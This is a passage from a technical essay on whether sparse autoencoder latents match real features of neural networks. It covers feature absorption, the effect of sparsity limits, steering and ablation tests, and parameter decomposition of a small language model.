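On a red triangle, the latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" give 0, 0 and 1. As Till points out, the latents for the single features need negative weights so that they don't activate when both features are present. If all three activated together, merging the features would not make the representation sparser.

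Till's larger worry is that merged latents take the place of rare features. Suppose there is also a rare feature, "striped", and the SAE has only three latents. Suppose too that every feature has length 1 when present, that all features are at right angles, and that λ is 0.1. Describing a red triangle with one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, or by about 0.059. Leaving "striped" without a latent adds 1 − λ, or 0.9, to the loss each time it occurs. So the SAE has a lower average loss with a red-triangle latent than with a striped one if red triangles are more than about 15 times as common as stripes.

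A fourth latent could represent "striped", but if images vary in how red and how triangular they are, the SAE may do better to use it for a second mixture of red and triangle in a different proportion. A larger dictionary could therefore fill up with slightly different versions of the same combination and still miss rare features.

In the comments on Till's essay, one reader described a toy model in which all the true features were at right angles to each other and the SAE had learned none of them individually. Till proposed adding a penalty for overlap between dictionary directions. Another reader tried this on a one-layer language model and reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. The experiment doesn't show that the directions in this less-overlapping dictionary are closer to the model's own.

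### Absorption

Merging can also happen without any extra latents if one feature implies another, as "begins with ap" implies "begins with a". Suppose "begins with a" is the direction (1, 0) and "begins with ap" is the direction (0, 1), so that "apple" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to represent "apple". If the "ap" latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can represent "apple" by itself, and the "a" latent then does not activate even though "apple" begins with "a".

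This is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) discusses. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) says that SAEs improve their sparsity "by mixing hierarchical features together". The label on an absorbed latent is misleading because the latent has exceptions that nobody would guess from the label. Ablating the latent is also misleading, because the information that "apple" begins with "a" is still in the activation, as part of the "ap" latent's contribution.

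Peng and colleagues found a clear case in their SAEs for Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2. At three dictionary sizes, they took the latent that best detected words beginning with "a" and measured how many of the words with particular two-letter beginnings it fired on:

| Latents in the SAE | Active at a time | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
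| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, narrower latents cover words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the latent for "a". In the largest SAE, the latent for "a" covers nearly all its words again, even though the narrower latents are still there. If larger SAEs only divided features into smaller ones, the broad latent would not regain these words.

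### The wrong number of active latents

The largest SAE in the table differs from the other two in sparsity as well as size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied sparsity by itself, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. Their smallest case had five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

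An SAE that could use two latents per input on average learned all five features exactly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 latents per input, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features each took on some of the fifth, which tended to occur with them. When the researchers made the correlation negative, those latents took on a negative amount of the fifth feature.

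A triangle latent can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error by including some red. Suppose half of all images are red, but 80% of images with a triangle are red, and the SAE has no active latent available for red. Its fixed offset can add 0.5 of red to every reconstruction, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25. If the triangle latent adds another 0.3, reconstructions of images with triangles contain 0.8 of red, and their error falls to 0.16. If only 20% of images with triangles are red, subtracting 0.3 reduces the error by the same amount. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative mixtures to be common in language models because most topics exclude each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

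A larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, compared an SAE trained to use five latents with one given the true directions and the same limit. The true directions gave a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE's incorrect directions gave 2.73. So with too few active latents, better reconstruction can be a sign of worse features. Allowing too many active latents also produced latents that mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

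These experiments assume that true features exist and that there is a correct number of active ones. To estimate that number for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how far activations extend along the directions of latents that should be inactive. If each latent matches one feature, and that feature is absent from most inputs, the measure should be close to zero. On the artificial data with 50 features, it was lowest at 11 active latents. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when SAEs used fewer than about 200 active latents, and SAEs with around 200 were also best at detecting known concepts. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and the recommendation for Gemma Scope 2, which covers different models, was 30 to 60.

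There may be no number of active latents that suits every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner with 750 active than with 200, while others seemed more mixed. Still, the results weaken the argument that composite latents show a network has no basic features, because an SAE can combine perfectly separate features into composites.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues also predict which latents should remain as a dictionary grows. They assume, as in their uniqueness theorem, that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of the M directions in an atomic dictionary. They then ask what an SAE finds if it has fewer than M latents and can only approximate the activations.

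Their answer, Theorem 2, is the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. There is then a constant C, independent of the sizes of both dictionaries, such that an SAE with m latents recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

To recover a feature, the SAE must have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem requires the SAE to use up to K latents at a time and to come within a fixed factor of the lowest possible error. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the values of the active features must vary freely. Under these conditions, a growing SAE keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

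The proof shows that if an SAE accurately reconstructs activations from one group of K features, some group of its latents must span nearly the same subspace as those features. As with the floor and the walls, single features then appear where these subspaces meet.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. With 10,000 latents, and if C were as small as 1, the theorem would guarantee the 100 most common features. If frequency is instead inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, the theorem doesn't guarantee even the most common feature until the dictionary holds more than a third of all the features. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations by Peng and colleagues, so the theorem probably understates what training can achieve.

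### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with about 90 million embedded texts and nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The prediction about size did fairly well, as about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. For the Gemini model, they also trained SAEs with a new seed and others with 128 active latents, which gives two useful comparisons:

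| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE | Matched in every larger SAE, with k raised to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Retraining a dictionary of 32,768 latents at the same size with a new seed loses nearly half its directions, and moving to larger dictionaries loses only a few more. Splitting therefore explains little of the instability at this size. It matters much more at 512 latents, where a new seed preserves almost every direction but about two fifths are missing from at least one larger dictionary.

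The results in the last column are harder to reconcile with the theory, which assumes the same sparsity in every dictionary. Raising k lowered the share of matches at all three sizes. At 512 and 4,096, this could be because some of the larger SAEs still had a smaller k. That explanation doesn't work at 32,768, where both larger SAEs also had 128 active latents. On the Nemotron model, however, the share at that size rose slightly, from 38.9% to 41.5%.

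A latent can pass the test of persistence even if the larger SAE has merged it with something else, because the threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of only 0.7. An equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so "red triangle" would count as a match for "red". Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they fire and how strongly, which is a useful check, and found that 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at 4,096.

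The recovery principle also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Latents that fired often in both collections were more likely to match, as the principle predicts.

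The comparison shows that similar overall statistics in the two collections don't fully explain the SAEs' agreement. But principal components are a weak baseline, because each must be at right angles to all the others and the set changes with the mix of topics. The abstraction view also predicts some overlap, since any two large collections of text will share many regularities, such as recipes and dates.

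Peng and colleagues also predicted that large SAEs would contain both broad and narrow features. They tested this on words and their first letters, cities with their countries and continents, and species names with their biological classification. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it on half of the data and tested that latent on the other half. At every level, average detection was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In the largest Gemini SAE, they also found 114,762 pairs of latents in which the broader one usually fires when the narrower one does. One chain of these pairs runs from food to potatoes to hash browns.

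### Atoms and molecules

To explain why broad latents disappear and return, Peng and colleagues compare latents in small SAEs to molecules, because these latents mix atomic directions. For example, a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat", might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). "Pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is.

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns a mixture of all three, close to (2, 1, 1), which fires on every pet.
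- With two latents, it learns "pet and dog", (1, 1, 0), and "pet and cat", (1, 0, 1). No latent fires on every pet any more.
- With three latents, it can learn the atoms, and a latent for "pet" returns.

The last step depends on two conditions. First, the atoms are useful only if "pet" and "dog" sometimes have different values, as in the activation (2, 1, 0). If the values were always equal, the two molecules would already be exact, and a third latent would add nothing. Second, the SAE must be able to use two latents for one pet. If it can use only one, a spare latent may be best used for another molecule, such as (2, 1, 0), as Till predicted. The dispute over whether larger dictionaries approach the atoms is therefore largely about sparsity.

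A control experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this. In their main experiment, k rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they set k to 128 for the smaller SAEs as well, the "a" latent no longer vanished and then returned. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. The table for "a" is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of dictionary size than it appears, because the broad latent's return coincided with a fourfold increase in k.

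The same point applies to the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries 128-fold, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. On Peng and colleagues' account, we should expect composites under those conditions. They interpret a well-known cluster in an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet the same way. Its latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, perhaps because they all contain an atom for San Francisco. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAEs, latents for beginnings of words had a median similarity of 0.144 at a dictionary size of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072, though k also doubled.

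Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms in their molecules, but a larger SAE might split these latents further. They also trained their SAEs on embeddings, which are a model's final output. No later layer uses them, so even a stable atom might not be a unit that the model computes with.

Repeating the meta-SAE analysis on GPT-2 with different limits on the number of active latents could distinguish between the two views. The results would support realism if, once the limit was high enough, stable latents for its constituents replaced the "Einstein" latent and remained when the dictionary grew further. They would support the abstraction view if the constituents kept dividing or recombining at every setting. If an Einstein latent remained alongside those for scientists and Germany, that would suggest that GPT-2 stores information about him that the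 other latents don't capture.

### A parent that is active whenever its child is

Even with the right sparsity and unlimited data, the ambiguity about "animal" and "dog" remains. The data don't settle the direction of a "child" feature that never occurs without its "parent". With "animal" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), the earlier example was

2 (1, 0) + 1 (0, 1) = 3 (1, 0) + 1 (−1, 1)

Peng and colleagues give the general rule. If the parent has direction p and value a, and the child has direction c and value b, then for any λ of zero or more (here λ is a free number, not the sparsity penalty),

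a p + b c = (a + λb) p + b (c − λp)

The example uses λ = 1. With λ = 2, the same activation is 4 (1, 0) + 1 (−2, 1). Each latent fires on the same texts whatever the value of λ. Changing λ changes the value of "animal" and the direction of "dog", while the direction of "animal" and, apart from scaling, the value of "dog" stay the same. The condition that directions must not come close to cancelling out excludes very large values of λ, which make the two directions nearly opposite, but it still allows a range of values.

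Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families in which a parent always occurs with exactly one of two children. If a family is common enough, a dictionary with room for three latents per family will contain one latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child. The theorem does not guarantee the directions of these latents.

Absorption comes from applying the same rule in the opposite direction, with λ = −1. The activation (2, 1) then becomes 1 (1, 0) + 1 (1, 1). On a text where both values are 1, the activation is (1, 1) and the parent's value falls to zero, so the "animal" latent misses a dog. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child's value can exceed its parent's. The absorbed description of the activation (1, 2) would be −1 (1, 0) + 2 (1, 1), which is impossible because latents can't be negative. So unless the "dog" value sometimes exceeds the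 "animal" value, the data don't determine when each latent fires.

When λ is 0, the dog direction contains only what sets dogs apart from other animals, which corresponds to the difference in a scholastic definition. When λ is −1, it also contains "animal", which corresponds to the whole species. The label "dog" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the direction includes "animal". Aquinas's "body" is ambiguous in a similar way, because it can name a part or the whole.

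The comparison between the "animal" feature and a genus fails in two respects. Harper held that animality and rationality are a single reality in a human being, but the values of "animal" and "dog" can vary separately, so the activation contains two quantities whatever the value of λ. Also, a text can mention an animal without saying what kind it is, although every actual animal is of some kind. "Animal" is therefore a better candidate for a component than a genus is.

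The direction of "animal" is also well defined if there are several kinds of animal. Activations for dogs lie in one plane and activations for cats in another, and the planes meet along that direction. The only thing the data don't determine is which direction in the dog plane represents "dog" alone. The network's computation may determine it. If one layer writes 3 (1, 0) for an animal and a later layer adds (−1, 1) for a dog, then λ = 1 describes the sum that the network carried out, even though the finished activation is the same for every λ.

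## Does the network use the features?

We can't tell from the activations alone which direction represents only "dog", but we might be able to tell from the layers before and after them. If a latent matches a real component, some earlier part of the network should write its direction and some later part should respond to it. Removing the component should then change the network's later computation in a way that removing an arbitrary vector would not. Researchers have looked for such effects by altering activations and, more recently, by examining the weights.

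### Why steering is weak evidence

The best-known steering result comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the direction could change the output in the way its label suggested. But the latent doesn't reach such values in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the direction when processing an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. A direction can also change the output by changing several variables at once, as the bear direction did in the network whose circuits read only fur and size.

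Almost any direction has some effect if the researcher adds enough of it. A neuron takes the dot product of its weights w with the activation, so adding a vector v at strength α changes the neuron's input by α(w · v). The dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. If w and v are two such vectors, adding v shifts the neuron's input by about 0.18 at a strength of 5 and by about 3.6 at a strength of 100.

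Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a model that estimates the properties of galaxies from telescope data. One of its inputs is a map that marks which pixels contain a detected object. When Kendiukhov moved the map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the median brightness estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55 units. Kendiukhov then subtracted the average activation with moved maps from the average with correct ones, and added the difference to the activations halfway through the encoder. At a strength of 4, this restored 46% of the lost brightness, while a random vector of the same length restored 5%. At a strength of 8, this restored 89% and the random vector restored 66%, so most of the restored brightness no longer depended on the vector's direction.

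Even a well-controlled intervention supports only a narrow conclusion, as the refusal direction showed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that an effect on refusal may not hold for new kinds of prompt, and that researchers' findings depend on which experiments they run. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

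### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Steering and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this with the simple network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose features are known. The network had 8 dimensions for 32 features, of which it stored 22 and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents. The good SAE used 4 latents at a time, and the deliberately degraded one used 13.

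For each stored feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign. Bal then presented the feature alone, set that latent to zero, and compared the fall in the feature's output with the average movement of the other outputs. In the good SAE, the median ratio was 169. In the degraded SAE, it was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired in 500 samples that contained their feature. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The good SAE had 2 (9%).

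Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the usual test of geometric recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The body of the paper doesn't support this. It names only one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92, and only about 11% of features passed in the degraded SAE. Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, which led to different weights. In the repeat, 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had an inert latent. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 features had an inert latent, the same as before. The lower figures are the better estimate for matches that look successful, though they come from a single training run of each SAE.

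The inert matches in the repeat were among the closest, with similarities from 0.986 to 0.9998. They occurred because the network stored some features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A latent along (1, 0) matches both if one ignores the sign, but latents can't be negative, so it fires only for the first. In the good SAE, one latent fired on every sample of feature 1 but never on feature 8, which pointed the opposite way.

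Setting this latent to a negative value by hand raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs. This steering result suggests that the latent represents feature 8 very well, but ablating the latent has no effect, and someone monitoring it would never detect feature 8.

These results show that a matching direction is not enough to conclude that a latent does a feature's job. They don't cast doubt on the features themselves, which the toy network certainly stores. Part of the problem is the matching rule, since requiring the signs to agree would have removed all five inert matches in the repeat.

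Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. A language model has no known features, so Bal used the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts as each concept's direction and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. The median ablation ratio for the seven was 1.63, where 1 means removing the latent affected its own concept no more than the others. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast with the toy network is large.

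### Removing latents for single tokens

Realists should expect their strongest evidence to come from features for single tokens, because a transformer adds each token's embedding to the residual stream. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected latents whose directions resembled one token's embedding much more than any other's. Wherever such a latent fired, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and measured the change in that token's logit, the score that determines its probability in the output. As controls, they removed other latents in the same SAE that fired about as strongly.

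Removing a single-token latent lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing a control in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. The last column below gives the share of latents whose token stayed within about twice its original rank when they applied the model's output step directly to the altered activation:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their rank |
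|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The effect also depended on depth. With the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing latents in early layers disturbed the following layers more than removing them in late layers did.

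Some effect is unsurprising given how Cho and colleagues selected latents. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding directly lowers that token's score. They therefore also compared single-token latents with others that were equally well aligned with an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases, which is better evidence that these latents have a specific role.

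The last column is harder for a realist to explain. With LlamaScope SAEs, nearly every token kept its rank after its latent was removed, so something else in the activation must have supported it. The cause could be redundancy in the network or the way the SAE's dictionary divides the activation among latents. Suppose an activation has a value of 10 along a token's direction. One SAE might represent this with a single latent, and another with two nearly parallel latents at 5 each. Removing one latent removes the whole value in the first case and half of it in the second, although the network is the same.

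The LlamaScope results come from different models than the others, so the models may explain part of the gap. But SAE families also differed on the same Gemma model. For 627 tokens that had a latent in both families, removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than removing the GemmaScope latent. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, but JumpReLU latents had the larger effect in a separate comparison where only the activation function differed, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other details of training caused the difference.

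If a latent were simply a component of the network, its causal role shouldn't depend on how researchers trained the SAE. A realist can still say that the component is the token's embedding, which some SAEs split among several latents. That is plausible for tokens because researchers can check the embedding directly. For most other latents, they have no independent way to tell what the undivided component would be.

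### Fifteen dictionaries and one task

Kendiukhov's work on AION-1 includes the most direct measurement of how much steering depends on which SAE is used. Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs on the same layer, with 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents and k set to 16, 32 or 64. Six repeated a configuration with a new seed. For each SAE, Kendiukhov built a steering vector from the latents that best distinguished correct maps from moved ones, then measured how much of the lost brightness the vector restored. All the vectors had the same length, but the steering strengths are on a different scale from those in the earlier experiment.

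| Source of the steering vector | Lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| The 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, with a median of 52.2% |
| Difference between the two average activations | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, so the latents are related to how AION-1 uses the map. But 13 of the 15 did worse than subtracting one average from another. Three SAEs with 2,048 latents and k = 32, which differed only in their seeds, restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A researcher who trained only one of these could have reached either a fairly favourable or an unfavourable conclusion about SAEs.

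Reconstruction quality didn't predict how well an SAE worked for steering either. The SAE with the lowest error left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and restored 53.5% of the brightness. The best SAE for steering left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents were in use.

A difference between averages mixes together everything that distinguishes the two conditions, so it is unlikely to be a basic component. Yet it steers better than most of the SAEs, so success at steering is a poor measure of whether a direction is a basic component. The comparison doesn't show that any particular latent is unreal, because it used vectors that combined several latents and covered only one layer of one unusual model.

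### Recognising features from the weights

StefanHex, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, proposed a test that avoids this difficulty. A researcher receives five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell them apart without using the dataset, though they may use an individual prompt. This is easy in the toy networks because the weights line up with the stored directions. If SAE latents are also a property of the network, its weights should let the researcher identify the real ones too.

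StefanHex gives two examples of latents that the test should catch. If a model's training data contained no Wikipedia articles, an SAE trained on the model's activations for text that includes them may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style. StefanHex would not call this a feature of the model, because nothing in training would have led the model to dedicate a direction to it. In the second example, an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk learns a latent for "strategic deception", but the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics. The latent detects deception in these games but misses it elsewhere.

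A weight-based method from Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, goes part of the way towards such a test. They multiply a latent's vectors by the model's own weights, which requires no text:

- The encoder's row and the token embeddings show which input tokens tend to make the latent fire.
- The decoder direction and the output weights show which tokens the latent makes more likely.
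- The decoder direction and the next layer's attention weights show how the latent affects the movement of information between tokens. In attention, each position sends out a query, and the model compares it with a key from every earlier position to decide where to look. A latent can change a position's query, its key or both.

About a quarter of the latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 make a coherent group of tokens more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", by Liu and Deng's criteria. They set their thresholds at the median of one reference layer, so the exact share depends partly on that choice. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses different vectors for input and output tokens, early-layer latents align with input tokens and late-layer latents with output tokens. In Gemma 2, the number of latents with a specialised role in attention rises and falls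 every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama does not alternate in this way, and its latents do not show this pattern.

Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a latent changed the logit of its predicted token more than removing a control latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the predicted latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Removing latents that they expected to affect queries changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing controls did.

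This is good evidence that later layers respond to many latents in specific, predictable ways. But the controls were other latents, not invented directions as StefanHex proposed. An invented direction might do well too. If one direction makes "ice" more likely and another makes "freezer" more likely, the direction halfway between them makes both words more likely. The method also doesn't show whether earlier layers write a latent's direction, as the test of priority to the whole requires.

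### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple mechanisms, doesn't need an SAE at all. Most of its methods build on the fact that a weight matrix W is a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. Given an activation x, it outputs (v · x)u. For example, if v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and x = (3, 4), the output is (0, 3). If a piece is a real mechanism of the network, then the network reads v and writes u, whether or not an SAE has a latent for either direction.

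A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, just as a vector does, so the method needs further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three: the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how the methods pursue these aims. The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses pieces as large as the whole network and keeps those with the most influence on each example. The stochastic version uses the small pieces above and trains a second network to predict which ones an input needs. It can handle somewhat larger networks, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that it also identifies the known mechanisms of toy models better.

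*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced the successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD tests a strict version of the claim that the network needs only a few pieces for a given input. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as necessary. It can't try every combination, so it samples some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

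This condition should prevent the splitting that SAEs suffer from. Suppose a matrix copies every vector in a plane to the next layer. Two pieces are enough, one for each axis. A decomposition might instead use three pieces that read and write along the directions 120° apart, and treat only one as necessary for each input. On (1, 0), the first piece alone gives the right output, (1, 0). But if the second piece is also on, the output is (1.25, −0.43), and with all three it is (1.5, 0). The extra pieces were therefore not irrelevant. (Any other pair of perpendicular directions would copy the plane as well as the axes do, so this example settles the plane but not the directions within it.)

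Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside the embeddings. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the model used only about 10,000 in total and about 205 on an average token. In a separate test, they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. The network therefore seems to determine the number of VPD pieces in use much more than it determines the size of an SAE's dictionary.

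Some pieces have a clear function. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces made little difference. The behaviour is spread over several attention heads, so the mechanism does not match a single unit of the architecture.

It is less clear how well the pieces reproduce the model. With all of them on, the prediction loss is 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the necessary ones on, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model achieved after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the supposedly irrelevant pieces also changes the predictions. The divergence between the altered and original predictions (zero if they agree) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25.3 after 160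 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the decomposition meets its own strict condition only approximately.

Some pieces also took part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative. These pieces resemble the latent that matched two opposite features in Bal's network. Bushnaq and colleagues consider pieces that meet all their conditions strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

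Like SAEs, VPD assumes that only a few units matter at a time. A reader of the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the most important circuits may be active on a large share of tokens. A defender of the method replied that it should be able to separate such circuits in theory, but didn't know whether it could yet do so in practice. If it can't, that would be a serious limitation for the drawing network, which has fifty variables active on every request.

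### The part that SAEs leave out

Removing latents does not test the reconstruction error e, which is not part of any latent. Even a small error can have a large effect. If e has 10% of an activation's squared length, its length is about 32% of the activation's. In 768 dimensions, an error of this size pointing in a random direction would typically change the input to a neuron with unit-length weights by only about 1% of the activation's length. If it pointed along the neuron's weights, the change could be up to 32%. So if leaving e out greatly damages the output, e probably contains directions that the network uses.

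There is some evidence that the network uses the features. Using Gao and colleagues' largest SAE in a single layer reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. StefanHex mentions experiments from 2024 which suggested that SAE errors have an abnormal effect on a model's output. VPD does about as well as Gao and colleagues' SAE while replacing every layer outside the embeddings. Depending on how Bushnaq and colleagues removed pieces, their model performed like one trained with 8% to 27% of the original compute. They warn that this comparison assumes both original models used compute with similar efficiency, which may be false.

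A realist can attribute the error to rare features that the SAE had no room for. If so, larger dictionaries should steadily reduce the damage and leave the existing latents in place. The damage could also come from variables that SAEs of any size represent badly, such as curved shapes or quantities that are always active. For example, the dictionary might be missing part of Engels and colleagues' circle.

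### Predictions for further experiments

The views differ in what they predict about interventions and weights. The last column below is for the view that features are variables that the network uses but not parts that add up to the activation, as in the thousand-animal model:

| Experiment | Latents match components | Latents are abstractions | Latents match variables that are not parts |
|---|---|---|---|
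| Remove one latent's contribution | One function changes, and latents from different SAEs give the same result | Several functions change, or the result depends on the SAE | The expected function changes along with related ones, as removing "bear" also reduces fur |
| Search earlier layers for weights that write its direction | Such weights exist | The weights write other directions | Such weights may or may not exist |
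| Search later layers for circuits that read its direction | Specific circuits read it | The circuits read other directions | Many circuits reuse it |
| Add up all the directions that circuits read, each multiplied by its value | The sum is the activation | The sum may match the activation, but its terms are not the latents | The sum differs from the activation |

The 67-million-parameter model would be a good place to try all four, because Bushnaq and colleagues have already decomposed its weights. Researchers could train SAEs with many seeds on its residual stream, keep the latents that recur, and compare their directions with those that the pieces of the decomposed weights read and write. Adding invented directions to the comparison would make it the test that StefanHex proposed. If the recurring latents matched both the directions read and the directions written, and the invented directions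 did not, that would be the strongest evidence yet that the latents are components. If the latents matched only the directions that later pieces read, the network would be using them as variables without having built its activations from them.
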